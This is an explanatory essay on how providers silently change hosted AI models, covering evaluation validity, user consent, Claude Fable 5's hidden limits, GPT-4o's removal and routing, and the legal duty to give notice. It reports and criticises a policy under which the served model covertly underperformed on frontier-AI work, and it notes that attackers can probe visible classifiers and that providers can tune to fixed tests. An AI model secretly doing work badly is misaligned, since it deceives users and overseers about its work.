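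Refusal behaviour may also change less between versions than people fear. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that it was more stable within model families than across them. On a set of texts about demographic groups, the rate of harmful compliance stayed below 0.12% from Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.1 8B. The paper concludes that one snapshot reasonably represents models with the same kind of safety training. The results for models acting as agents in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) are less reassuring. Some newer versions were harder to push into unsafe behaviour than their predecessors, but the improvement varied between families.

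If most updates are harmless or helpful, an old evaluation result is a reasonable first guess about the current system. It is a poor basis for decisions that depend on rare failures, because average performance can stay stable while behavior changes greatly in the cases that matter most. Internal tests can also miss problems, as they did with OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update.

Behaviour also varies between releases, when developers are less likely to publish new results. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates of misbehaviour and found that, for a typical category, the rate varied more during the life of one GPT-5-series model than it changed from one model to the next. They caution that updates to the system prompt and other adjustments affected this comparison. Such changes to the served system are difficult for outside evaluators because a safety report from launch day cannot cover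 them. Changes in what people asked may also explain some of the variation.

The reply defends updating but gives no reason to do it silently. A company can fix its classifier and publish the date of the change on the same day. If it has also repeated the safety tests, it can publish the new results next to the old ones. Abraham and Bucknall propose rules for when a change should require this. The company can keep a few details secret, such as how an attack worked, and still disclose that something changed.

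Outsiders can also do some of the re-testing. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulations with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent private data. That is accurate enough to detect a large increase in a common kind of misbehaviour, but not a small change in a rare one.

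### Claims that last

An evaluator can still make a true and useful claim about a hosted model by limiting the claim to one endpoint, configuration and period. For example, "Model X refuses 95% of harmful requests" could become "Between June 3 and June 10, model X refused 950 of 1,000 harmful requests sent through the developer's own API from a US account, with no added system prompt and no fallback." Readers can then judge how closely their own situation matches. Someone using the same model in a chatbot in Japan six months later would know to treat the figure as a rough guide.

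To support such a claim, the evaluator has to keep more than the answers:

- the model identifier in each request and in each reply
- the host, region and type of account
- the system prompt, sampling settings and available tools
- the time of each request
- whether the model or the service refused, and whether a fallback answered

Repeating some of the questions at the end of the test also helps detect changes. If an evaluator asks the same 200 questions on the first and last days and the results differ by more than chance would explain, the system probably changed during the test, and a single average would mix two systems. Matching results are weaker evidence that the system stayed the same. For example, tests before and after the last week of April 2025 could both have reached the old GPT-4o and missed the sycophantic version in between.

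Some evaluation findings stay valid longer than others. If a provider keeps its promise not to alter a snapshot's weights, any capability that evaluators have elicited from them remains, even if a new classifier now hides it. A finding that the service blocks certain requests can go out of date sooner, because the provider can change the classifier at any time. Safety failures also stay informative longer than clean results. If an evaluator finds a way to get dangerous help in June, the next evaluator can try that method in December, but after a clean result in June, the next evaluator has to run the whole test again.

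## What silent changes do to user consent

An evaluator who learns that a model has changed can rerun the test. A user, however, may choose a particular model, pay for it, and build a working routine or a private relationship around it, then get answers from another system without having agreed to the switch.

### What valid consent needs

Much of the philosophy of consent comes from medicine, where a patient's agreement separates an operation from an assault. In their textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress hold that informed consent requires a competent patient who receives the relevant information, understands it and agrees voluntarily. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's principles for research on people, also gives participants the right to withdraw at any time without reprisal.

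A user's consent to a hosted model requires information about what matters, a real choice and a way to withdraw. A provider can meet one of these conditions and fail another. A company that hears of an update a month ahead has the information, but it has little choice if all its software depends on that provider. A subscriber who can cancel at any time is able to withdraw, but will not do so over a change that nobody mentioned.

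No provider can tell users everything, so it matters which facts consent depends on. The philosopher Tom Dougherty, writing about sexual consent in 2013, argued that deception undermines consent when it hides a deal-breaker, a fact that would have made the person refuse. Onora O'Neill has stressed that people agree to things under a description. A patient who agrees to a cholesterol test has not agreed to an HIV test, even if the laboratory could run both on one sample. Similarly, someone who selects GPT-4o from a menu has agreed to talk to GPT-4o, which is different from agreeing to talk to whichever model OpenAI prefers for that message.

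### Why a new server is different from a new model

Dougherty's test explains why nobody asks users before moving a service to another server. If the answers, the price and the legal protections stay the same, hardly anyone would refuse if asked. Consent matters when someone would refuse. A hospital that has to keep patient records in Europe, for example, has good reason to object to a move to Virginia, and providers offer regional endpoints for such customers.

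A new model nearly always changes the answers, so it is much more likely than relocation or replication to affect something a user relies on. But with enough users, almost any change will be unacceptable to somebody, as Hyrum's law suggests, and a provider cannot consult millions of people about every bug fix. In medical ethics, the test for what to disclose is often what a reasonable patient would want to know. A company that lists several models by name, and charges more for some of them, has already acknowledged that customers care which one they get, so it can hardly argue later that the difference was too small to mention.

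Users' consent concerns their own continued use, so they need to know when the model changes and be able to leave. It does not give them a veto over the provider's plans. A provider may retire a model over its users' objections, just as a newspaper can drop a columnist whom readers love. Those readers can cancel their subscriptions.

### Is accepting the terms of service enough?

A provider could reply that users already agreed when they accepted terms that let the company change its service. This argument has some merit, because adults can knowingly accept an open-ended arrangement, as people do when they subscribe to a weekly vegetable box without approving the contents each time.

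The subscriber, however, sees what is in the box and can cancel if they don't like it. A user of a silently changed model isn't told about the change, so they can't decide whether to leave because of it. A clause stating that the service may change gives no date or description of the change, and users must accept the clause or go without the service. Agreement in advance can plausibly cover later changes if users find out about them when they happen. Otherwise, the right to leave is of little use. Consumer law sets its own conditions for such clauses.

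A provider can refuse to help a user who breaks its terms of service, but those terms do not obviously permit it to accept a prohibited request, charge for it and secretly do the work badly. Anthropic briefly adopted a policy close to this in June 2026.

### Claude Fable 5's hidden limits

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. The launch post listed three areas where classifiers would hand requests to Claude Opus 4.8: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* points out that Anthropic promised in the post to tell users whenever this happened.

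The launch post did not mention a fourth area. On page 13 of the 319-page system card, Anthropic described safeguards against "frontier LLM development", such as building the systems that train large models or designing chips for them. According to the original text, which Willison (2026) reproduced, these safeguards "will not be visible to the user", and Fable would not fall back to another model. Anthropic would instead make Fable less effective at the task, and it named three methods:

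- Prompt modification changes the text that reaches the model, for example by adding an instruction the user cannot see.
- Steering vectors are lists of numbers that the provider adds to the model's internal calculations to push its answers in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights, often extra ones that the provider can switch on when needed.

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The share could have been much higher for the affected organisations. If 0.1% of organisations sent all the flagged requests and their total traffic was average, the limits would have applied to about 30% of their requests. Companies that build large models probably send more than average, which would lower this figure.

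Suppose an engineer at one of these companies asked Fable to speed up a training program. Fable might have returned working code that was slower than the code it could have written. The reply would have been correctly labeled as coming from Fable 5, so this was not model substitution as defined here. It was also not a silent update, because Anthropic had announced the policy for a named version. An auditor sampling ordinary traffic would have had almost no chance of noticing limits that applied so rarely.

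Anthropic's reason for the limits was different from its reason for hiding them. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) still says the company worries about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without equal safeguards. It adds that the company's terms already forbid using Claude to develop competing models, and that enforcing the ban with safeguards avoids helping those most willing to break it.

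Anthropic explained its secrecy in a statement that Willison also reproduced. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, which let Anthropic release the model quickly "with very few false positives". The blogger thezvi explains in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that an attacker who sees a switch to Opus knows that the last wording triggered the classifier, and can keep rewording the request until it gets through. To compensate, the provider has to block a wider range of requests, including many harmless ones.

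This is a serious argument, and thezvi grants that, judged only by the answers users would have received, hidden limits were the friendliest option. The objections concern what users could know:

- Users cannot report a false positive they cannot see. Visible mistakes are easier to correct. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* tells how the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade the day after launch and soon afterwards got a normal answer.
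- Hidden limits can spoil research. A scientist who tests a new training method with Fable's help might abandon a good idea because the model deliberately implemented it badly. Tests of Fable itself could also come out wrong. Some safety researchers could not tell whether their own work would count as frontier development.
- Distrust spreads much further than the limits do. If people behind 3% of requests worry about sabotage, thezvi argues, that does more damage than openly downgrading 0.3% of requests.

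The third objection is partly about Anthropic's motives. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with the company. The policy analyst Dean Ball called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. A company that secretly limits its competitors' work has a commercial interest in making those limits broad, and outsiders could not have checked how broad Anthropic's were.

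Under the Fable policy, two customers could have used the same model and only one received its best work. One reply is that every developer already limits its models without notice, since training makes them worse at some things. But a weakness from training affects everyone who uses the model, and independent testers can measure it.

Anthropic had disclosed the policy in general but hidden each use of it. People can sometimes consent to such an arrangement. In a placebo-controlled drug trial, researchers tell each participant beforehand that they may get a dummy pill, and participants agree to take part without knowing which pill they will get. They can leave the trial, and a doctor can look up what they took if something goes wrong. Fable's users would have had to find a paragraph on page 13 to learn of the policy, and even then they could not have found out whether it had affected any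 of their answers.

Anthropic reversed the policy late on June 10, the day after the launch. It apologised, called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that API customers would get a reason for each refusal. The system card's changelog lists the replacement under June 11. Anthropic warned that the visible version would produce more false positives while the company improved the classifiers, so users would lose access to Fable more often but would know when it happened.

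The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, had written that he could not trust the model for his own work. He welcomed the change but thought it did not fully restore trust. Without attestation of the whole served system, users have only Anthropic's word that the hidden limits are gone.

### GPT-4o's removal and return

OpenAI removed GPT-4o openly. On August 7, 2025, it launched GPT-5 as ChatGPT's new default and took GPT-4o away from most users. At the launch event, it had the old model write its own eulogy. People knew what had happened, but they had no time to prepare and no way to keep the model.

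Many users immediately objected under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days as an optional older model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI later acknowledged that some users had needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

After GPT-4o returned to the menu, users who selected it were still not guaranteed a reply from it. On September 2, OpenAI announced that some sensitive conversations would go to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". Later that month, users complained that ChatGPT was switching models mid-conversation. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that OpenAI was testing a safety router. When a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", the router could send a message to GPT-5 or a reasoning model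 designed to handle them with extra care. The switch was temporary and applied to one message at a time.

OpenAI had good reason to worry about these conversations, because the sycophancy it had rolled back in April is especially dangerous for someone in distress. But the router seems to have reacted to much more than distress. The Decoder reported on a user's technical review, which found that the router often sent harmless emotional or personal messages, as well as questions about the model's own persona or awareness, to the stricter model.

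ChatGPT did not announce the switches, but Turley wrote that it would tell users which model was active when they asked. This is weak notice, because people have to suspect a switch before they ask. The router also chose a model for every message, so the question might have gone to a different model from the previous message.

Nield reports in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that paying customers could not turn the router off at the time. One called the model menu "basically UI theater". The routing was model substitution by the definition used here. As with Fable, the company had described the practice in general without marking each instance. OpenAI later added automatic notices to its programming tool Codex, where rerouting had caused similar complaints.

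The two policies differ in whom they were supposed to protect. Anthropic wanted to prevent harm to others, and a provider does not need a user's permission to refuse to help cause such harm. OpenAI's router was mainly meant to protect the user, so overriding an adult's choice of model is harder to justify unless that user is in real danger.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after announcing the date on January 29. Users could cancel their subscriptions, but they could not keep the model. Four days later, OpenAI also removed `chatgpt-4o-latest` from the API. According to Wu, the newest fixed snapshot still available dated from November 2024, so people used to GPT-4o's 2025 behaviour had no version to return to.

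### What users objected to

Two studies of #keep4o posts on X suggest that many people cared about both losing the model and how OpenAI made the change. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts from August 6 to 14, 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks.

Lai then found that 27.7% of posts mentioning a loss of choice also used the language of rights or fair procedure, compared with 14.9% of other posts. Posts about lost choice were not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal. The difference in rights language is suggestive at best, because it came almost entirely from 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced". The 1,482 posts also came from only 381 accounts.

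Wu collected a larger sample of 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts, dating from August 2025 to March 2026, and used GPT-4o mini to sort them. Specific demands appeared in 27,560 posts, and a post could contain several. Of these posts, 46% contained demands for OpenAI to explain its changes, respond to users or take responsibility, and 42% contained demands for continued access to GPT-4o. Opposition to routing and other interventions in the model's behaviour appeared in 21%, and demands for compensation or similar redress in only 1%. Wu has so far checked the sorting of users' reasons on 200 posts, but not the sorting of their demands, so these percentages may change. Neither study can show what ChatGPT users in general thought, because people who did not mind the change had little reason to post under #keep4o.

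### What happens when people lose a companion

Other researchers have tried to measure the distress that silent changes cause users. The best-known case is Replika, an app that offers an AI friend or partner. In February 2023, after an order from Italy's data protection authority, the company removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. Companions that had returned users' advances now replied "let's change the subject". Users did not know why the app had changed or for how long, and moderators of a Reddit forum posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. In March, the company let people who had joined before February restore the old version.

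*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared Reddit posts from before and after the removal and found more signs of mourning and poor mental health afterward. In a separate survey, 101 users felt closer on average to their Replika than to their best human friend. The researchers recruited the respondents in Replika forums, where the most attached users are likely to gather.

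The switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5 seems to have had a milder effect. A comparison described in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) found negative reactions to both changes, but more sadness and stronger signs of loss among Replika users. With either product, signs of poor mental health were more common among people who wrote about the chatbot as a partner they were attached to.

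In the broadest study, *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compiled 30 cases in which a company changed or ended an AI companion, including GPT-4o's removal and ChatGPT's emotional routing. For 19 of these, they analysed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. They used three forums on other subjects as a comparison, to allow for events that affected everyone's mood.

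Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after the changes. The increases tended to be larger when a change cut off the ways people kept up the relationship and, for several outcomes, when the company did little to help users through the transition. But Do and colleagues included a case only if the companion disappeared altogether or users had visibly reacted badly, so the results are weak evidence about a typical update. The study also measured the language of whole forums, where the people posting after a change may differ from those who posted before it.

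A warning might have helped. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, cited by Do and colleagues, people who knew that an immersive AI interaction was about to end felt less loss than those for whom it ended suddenly. The effect was strongest among the most attached participants. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a qualitative study of companion forums, reports that people who blamed the platform for a change and thought it reversible could get stuck in long attempts to repair their companion. Closure was easier when users chose the ending themselves and understood it as final.

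When providers don't announce changes, users can also worry when nothing has changed. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) reports that 22% of the discussions about models on one companion forum concerned a personality that seemed to drift within a stable version. Some of these users may have noticed a real change to the system prompt or the router. Others may have seen only ordinary variation between answers, but they could not tell without a record of changes.

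### Four remedies

Providers can respond to these problems in four main ways.

| Remedy | What the user gets | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General notice | A dated public statement of what has changed, or of when the service may switch models | Does not show whether a particular answer was affected |
| Notice per response | A label on each answer from a different model or with reduced capability | Helps attackers probe safeguards, and comes after the switch |
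| Choice of version | Continued access to the old version, at least for a time | Costs computing capacity, and keeps old faults in use |
| Refusal instead of substitution | No answer, with a reason and perhaps an offer of another model | Leaves the user without help |

A general notice is enough when a change affects everyone in roughly the same way, as with a new default model. It works badly for routing, because someone who knows that ChatGPT sometimes reroutes emotional messages still does not know which model answered the last one. A label on the answer gives the user that information, and they can then disregard the answer or ask elsewhere. Neither kind of notice gives people a choice if every alternative has been removed, which was the main complaint in August 2025.

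For an ordinary upgrade, letting users choose the version does the most for consent, because they can try the new model before agreeing to it. The provider could still retire the old version after an overlap of a few months, which would give a novelist time to finish a book with the same model and a user of a companion app time to say goodbye.

Refusing a request, rather than switching models, suits tasks where an answer from an unexpected model is worse than none, such as checking prescriptions. It also lets the user decide whether to accept a substitute before one answers. Anthropic's API already handles flagged Fable requests this way.

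Safety repairs are harder because they often cannot wait. Medicine has a similar exception, in which doctors may treat an unconscious patient who needs immediate help. The emergency excuses them from asking first, but they still have to tell the patient afterwards what they did. A provider could follow the same rule by making an urgent repair at once and announcing it as soon as this is safe. The right remedy beyond that depends on the danger:

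- If a whole model has become harmful, as GPT-4o did in April 2025, the provider should replace it for everyone and publish a general notice the same day. A choice of version would keep the harmful one in use.
- If attackers have found a way around a classifier, the provider can tighten it immediately, announce the date and keep the method secret for a while. Harmless users whose requests it then blocks need a notice on each response so that they can appeal.
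- If a user seems to be in crisis, a refusal could be the worst response, because it might leave the person alone. Switching to a more careful model is reasonable, with a short label that does not interrupt the conversation. Some people may take even a gentle label as a rejection, so a provider should test the wording with users.
- If the request itself is dangerous, the provider can refuse it or use a visible fallback. An attacker learns something from either, and the provider has to accept that cost or block more broadly.

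Not every disruptive change is urgent. Do and colleagues found safety or regulatory reasons in 15 of their 30 cases and commercial or organisational reasons in 11. A company that wants to save computing capacity can usually give notice and keep the old version running for a while, though one that has run out of money may not be able to. Regulators often allow some time too. Italy's authority gave Replika 20 days to comply, which was enough to warn users that a change was coming.

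### People who never chose the model

All four remedies assume that the affected person is the user, but often it is someone else. A patient may get a prescription that a hospital checked with a model, and a tenant may get a rejection letter that a landlord's software drafted. Neither chose the model or accepted its terms, and neither would see a label on its responses.

A silent update can remove a protection that patients depend on, even though it cannot violate consent they never gave. The hospital tested the old model and may not know that it needs to test the new one. Notice therefore has to reach the hospital early enough for it to repeat the tests or switch the tool off, and it protects patients only if the hospital acts on it. For serious decisions, patients also need a way to find out that software was involved and to ask a person to look again, and the hospital has to keep a record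 of which model it used.

Outsiders can also have an interest in overriding a user's choice. People who might die in a biological attack never agreed to let the attacker choose an unrestricted model. Protecting them can justify a classifier that the user does not want and, in an emergency, installing it without warning. Their safety is a weaker argument for hiding the classifier's effects from the many harmless users it will catch by mistake, especially when the provider can refuse requests openly.

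## Duties to give notice of a change

Users can leave after a change, and evaluators can repeat their tests, only if they know about the change. Several laws and contracts require providers to give notice, but they differ in which changes count, whom the provider must tell, and how soon.

Suppose a provider keeps a model's weights but replaces its safety classifier. The old classifier blocked many harmless questions from biologists, so the new one lets more questions about toxins through. The new one also blocks more questions about overdoses, so a nurse who got an answer on Monday gets a refusal on Tuesday. The model identifier stays the same, and the provider doesn't announce the change.

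### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to keep two sets of documents up to date throughout a model's life. The first describes how the provider built and tested the model, and the provider must give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The second is for companies that build the model into their own products, and the provider must supply it without being asked. The provider must also publish a summary of the training data. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that break these rules.

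Neither set of documents is a notice to users. The set for other companies includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical specifications and training data. A new classifier need not change any of these, so the company that makes the nurse's software might not learn of it either.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a numerical threshold for model changes, but for a different purpose. A company that modifies somebody else's model may take on a provider's duties if it causes a "significant change" in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the Commission generally presumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the original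 model's training compute.

The compute threshold keeps small companies from becoming model providers by accident, and the European Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall below it. But it is a poor measure of how much the answers change. A provider can change them by rewriting a system prompt, which takes no training compute, or by adding a separately trained classifier, which does not modify the model. When the original developer trains its own model further, the Commission's guidelines treat the result as the same model at a later stage of its lifecycle. The guidelines are also not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

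The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show they comply with the Act, comes closer to covering the overnight change. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code applies only to models with "systemic risk" (roughly the most capable ones), not to the systems around them. But signatories agree that a risk assessment should consider the system's architecture and other software, because these affect how well safeguards work.

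Signatories send the AI Office a report on each of these models, explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. Under Measure 7.6, they must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, they must finish the new assessment and report before the change reaches the market.

The overnight change could therefore trigger a duty under the Code. Suppose the provider had told the AI Office that the risk from toxins was acceptable because its classifier blocked 99% of dangerous questions. If the new classifier blocks only 80%, the provider should have reassessed the risk before making the change. If it blocks 98%, the provider could reasonably decide that nothing material has changed. In either case the report goes to the AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary. The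 refusals to the nurse are not a systemic risk, so the Code does not require notice of them.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The report includes the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

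Under the law, each large developer has to explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a modification requires a report. The law sets no minimum size. As with behavioural compatibility, the answer depends on the criteria, and here the company that makes the change chooses them.

It is unclear whether a new classifier could count as a modification. *California SB 53* (2025) defines an AI model broadly, as a "machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs. A model together with its classifier fits that description. But the act defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, which suggests that the act applies to the trained model and not the filters around it.

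Two other duties in SB 53 may apply. A large developer must comply with its own framework, so if the framework promises to keep a certain classifier in place, quietly weakening that classifier would break the law. If the developer amends the framework instead, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A web page that still described the old classifier might break this rule, though the provider could reply that the description was true when it wrote it. Both arguments work only for dangers on the scale of a weapon or a major cyberattack, so they do not help the nurse.

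The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's rule on modified models almost word for word and, like that rule, lets large developers set the criterion. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and will let New York's attorney general seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. In November 2026 the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

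New York also requires large developers to file a statement of their owners, addresses and contacts, and to renew it when this information changes materially. A provider might therefore have to tell the state about a move to a new headquarters, but not about a weakened classifier.

An older California law applies to a broader range of changes. According to the summary at the start of California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the older law covers a "substantial modification" to a generative AI system or service, so a major classifier update might count. However, the developer only has to publish documentation about training data, which would not show what the service now blocks.

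### What consumers can expect

Consumer law is concerned with the service a person receives, so it matters less which component changed. Article 19 of the EU's Digital Content Directive (2019/770) covers digital services that a company supplies over time to people acting outside their trade or profession. They can be covered even if they provide personal data instead of paying. A company may change such a service beyond what it needs to do to keep its side of the contract, but only under these conditions:

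- The contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it.
- The consumer pays nothing extra.
- The company informs the consumer clearly about the change.
- If the change harms the consumer's use of the service in more than a minor way, the company explains it reasonably far in advance, in a form the consumer can keep, such as an email.

In the last case, the consumer can also end the contract free of charge within 30 days, unless the company lets them keep the unchanged service at no extra cost.

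If the nurse pays for a chatbot privately and uses it to study for an exam, Article 19 probably requires clear notice of the new classifier. If the refusals make the chatbot much less useful for studying, the nurse should also get advance warning and a chance to cancel. The hospital is not a consumer, so this rule gives it none of these rights, even if it uses the same chatbot to care for patients.

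The provider could argue that Article 19 does not cover the new classifier because it is a security update needed to keep the service in line with the contract. But Article 8 of the directive requires companies to inform consumers of such updates too. It would be harder to decide whether the harm was more than minor, because under the directive this depends partly on what is normal for services of the same type, and frequent changes are normal for chatbots.

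US federal law has no general equivalent of Article 19. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Commission, which enforces it, considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. Whether a silent change is deceptive therefore depends largely on what the company has led customers to believe.

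A provider that sells access to a named model and secretly serves a cheaper one misleads its customers about what they are buying. The overnight change is less clearly misleading. Adding a classifier does not contradict a promise of "strong safeguards", if that is all the provider has promised. But if the provider still advertises the service to nurses as a source of information about overdoses, that advertisement may now be misleading.

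A disclosure in the small print may not be enough, because the FTC looks at the overall impression a customer gets. If the rest of an offer leads customers to expect a model's full performance, a paragraph deep in a system card, such as the one where Anthropic disclosed Claude Fable 5's hidden limits, would be a weak defence.

### What the companies promise

In their general consumer terms from 2024 and 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept broad rights to change their services, but they promised different amounts of notice.

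OpenAI said it might change its services for legal or safety reasons, or in the ordinary course of development. It promised 30 days' notice of changes to its terms that seriously disadvantaged users, and advance notice if it discontinued a service. It made no similar promise about changes to how a service behaves. Anthropic reserved the right to modify its services at any time without notice, and said it would try to give reasonable notice if it stopped offering one. Google promised reasonable advance notice of material changes that harmed people's use of a service, except in urgent situations, such as when it needed to prevent abuse or fix security problems.

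Of the three, only Google's promise might cover the overnight change, and Google could reply that a safety classifier exists to prevent abuse. The companies' retirement policies do not help, because the model remains available under the same name. In the EU, however, a contract cannot take away a consumer's rights under Article 19, even with a clause that allows changes without notice.

| Rule | What triggers it | Whom the provider tells, and when | Does it cover the overnight change? |
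| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act documentation | The documents are out of date | The AI Office on request, and companies that build on the model | Only if the documents have to describe the classifier |
| EU Code of Practice | Something undermines the case that the risks are acceptable | The AI Office, before a deliberate change reaches the market | Yes, if the change seriously weakens a safeguard the report relies on |
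| SB 53, and the RAISE Act from 2027 | A new or substantially modified frontier model | The public, by the time of deployment | Probably not, unless the developer's own criteria include it |
| Article 19 | A change beyond what the contract requires | Consumers, in advance if the harm is more than minor | Probably for consumers, but not for businesses |
| FTC Act | A misleading claim, omission or practice | No general duty of notice | Only if the change makes the provider's claims misleading |
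| Google's consumer terms | A material change that harms use | Users, reasonably in advance | Possibly, unless an exception applies |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's consumer terms | The end of a service | Users, usually in advance | No |

None of these rules clearly requires the provider to tell an outside evaluator that its classifier changed on Monday night.

### Three triggers for disclosure

Abraham and Bucknall attribute part of the problem to terms such as "material change" and "substantial modification", which rarely come with a test of behaviour. They propose three triggers that are more specific, each with its own duty.

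| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | Benchmark results or refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts change beyond a threshold, or a new dangerous capability appears | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts shift beyond a threshold, for example in meaning or in how reliably they follow a required format | Update the documentation |
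| Component | The provider changes a system prompt, classifier, retrieval system, routing policy, tool, computing budget or tokenizer | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

The overnight change would set off the component trigger even if nobody had measured its effects. It would also set off the capability trigger if the service now refused far fewer of the safety prompts.

Abraham and Bucknall call their thresholds illustrative and give no numbers, and good numbers would be hard to choose. Suppose regulators test a service with 1,000 dangerous prompts, and it has a 95% chance of refusing each one. The refusal rates from two runs of the unchanged service would differ by more than one percentage point over a quarter of the time, so a one-point threshold would cause many false alarms. A five-point threshold would cause almost none, but it could miss a complete failure on one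 narrow topic.

The component trigger avoids this difficulty, but it could produce too many notices. A provider that adjusts its router every day would publish hundreds of entries a year, most of them unimportant. The triggers would work better together, with the log giving the date of each change and the tests showing which changes mattered.

A fixed test also gives providers a reason to optimise for it. A provider could adjust its new classifier until it handled all 1,000 known prompts correctly, even if it got worse at similar questions outside the set. This can happen unintentionally, because engineers who check every update against the same prompts will tend to keep the updates that pass. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly or giving qualified outsiders secret ones, but acknowledge that neither would remove the problem. The provider can also see secret prompts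 once somebody sends them to its API.

The proposal is designed for hosted services, where one company controls what users get. It would be harder to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can modify. Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist it because it would cost them money, expose them to more audits and limit their freedom to make silent changes.

### Permission to test

Outsiders can check for changes themselves only if the provider allows it. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers have terms that restrict benchmarking or might do so. Only Cohere explicitly bans using its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". The other five, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI, restrict the use of their services for competing products, and could plausibly apply that restriction to some benchmarking.

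Cohere also had the study's highest disclosure score as a share of the points available to it. A developer can publish a lot about its models and still make that information hard for others to check.

In July 2025, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause on competing products. Press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns, but the company told WIRED that it would keep providing access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. A university laboratory that sells no competing model probably faces less risk of losing access, but under an ambiguous clause it still depends on the developer's goodwill.

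Abraham and Bucknall propose a safe harbour to protect people who benchmark models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, they might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a fixed period.

Auditors should give notice only after testing, so that the provider cannot single out their requests. A strict ban on commercial purposes could exclude professional auditing firms, and perhaps a private hospital that wants to test a product it pays for. Auditors would also need protection against account closures, because a provider can use them to stop an audit without suing anyone.

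### Medical devices and changes agreed in advance

US rules for medical devices offer a different way to handle frequent updates. Normally, a manufacturer needs new clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a device with a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For AI software that its maker regularly retrains, this could mean a new application for each update. In 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to accept "predetermined change control plans". Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again.

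The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan have three parts:

- a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including the results a new version has to achieve
- an assessment of the changes' benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks

Suppose a company sells software that looks for collapsed lungs in X-ray images. Its plan might let it retrain the software on images from new types of scanner and release any version that finds at least 95% of the collapsed lungs in a separate test set. If the company wants the software to look for tumours too, it has to go back to the FDA.

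Congress allowed the FDA to require labelling for safe use of the device as it changes, and notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

A regulator could authorise a similar plan for a model's safety classifier. The provider could replace the classifier on any night, as long as the new one blocked at least 99% of a hidden set of dangerous questions and no more than 2% of a set of ordinary clinical ones. The provider would have to run both tests before the switch and publish the date and results. If the new classifier failed either test, the provider would have to keep the old one or ask for a review. The plan could also allow emergency repairs, with notice and testing soon afterwards.

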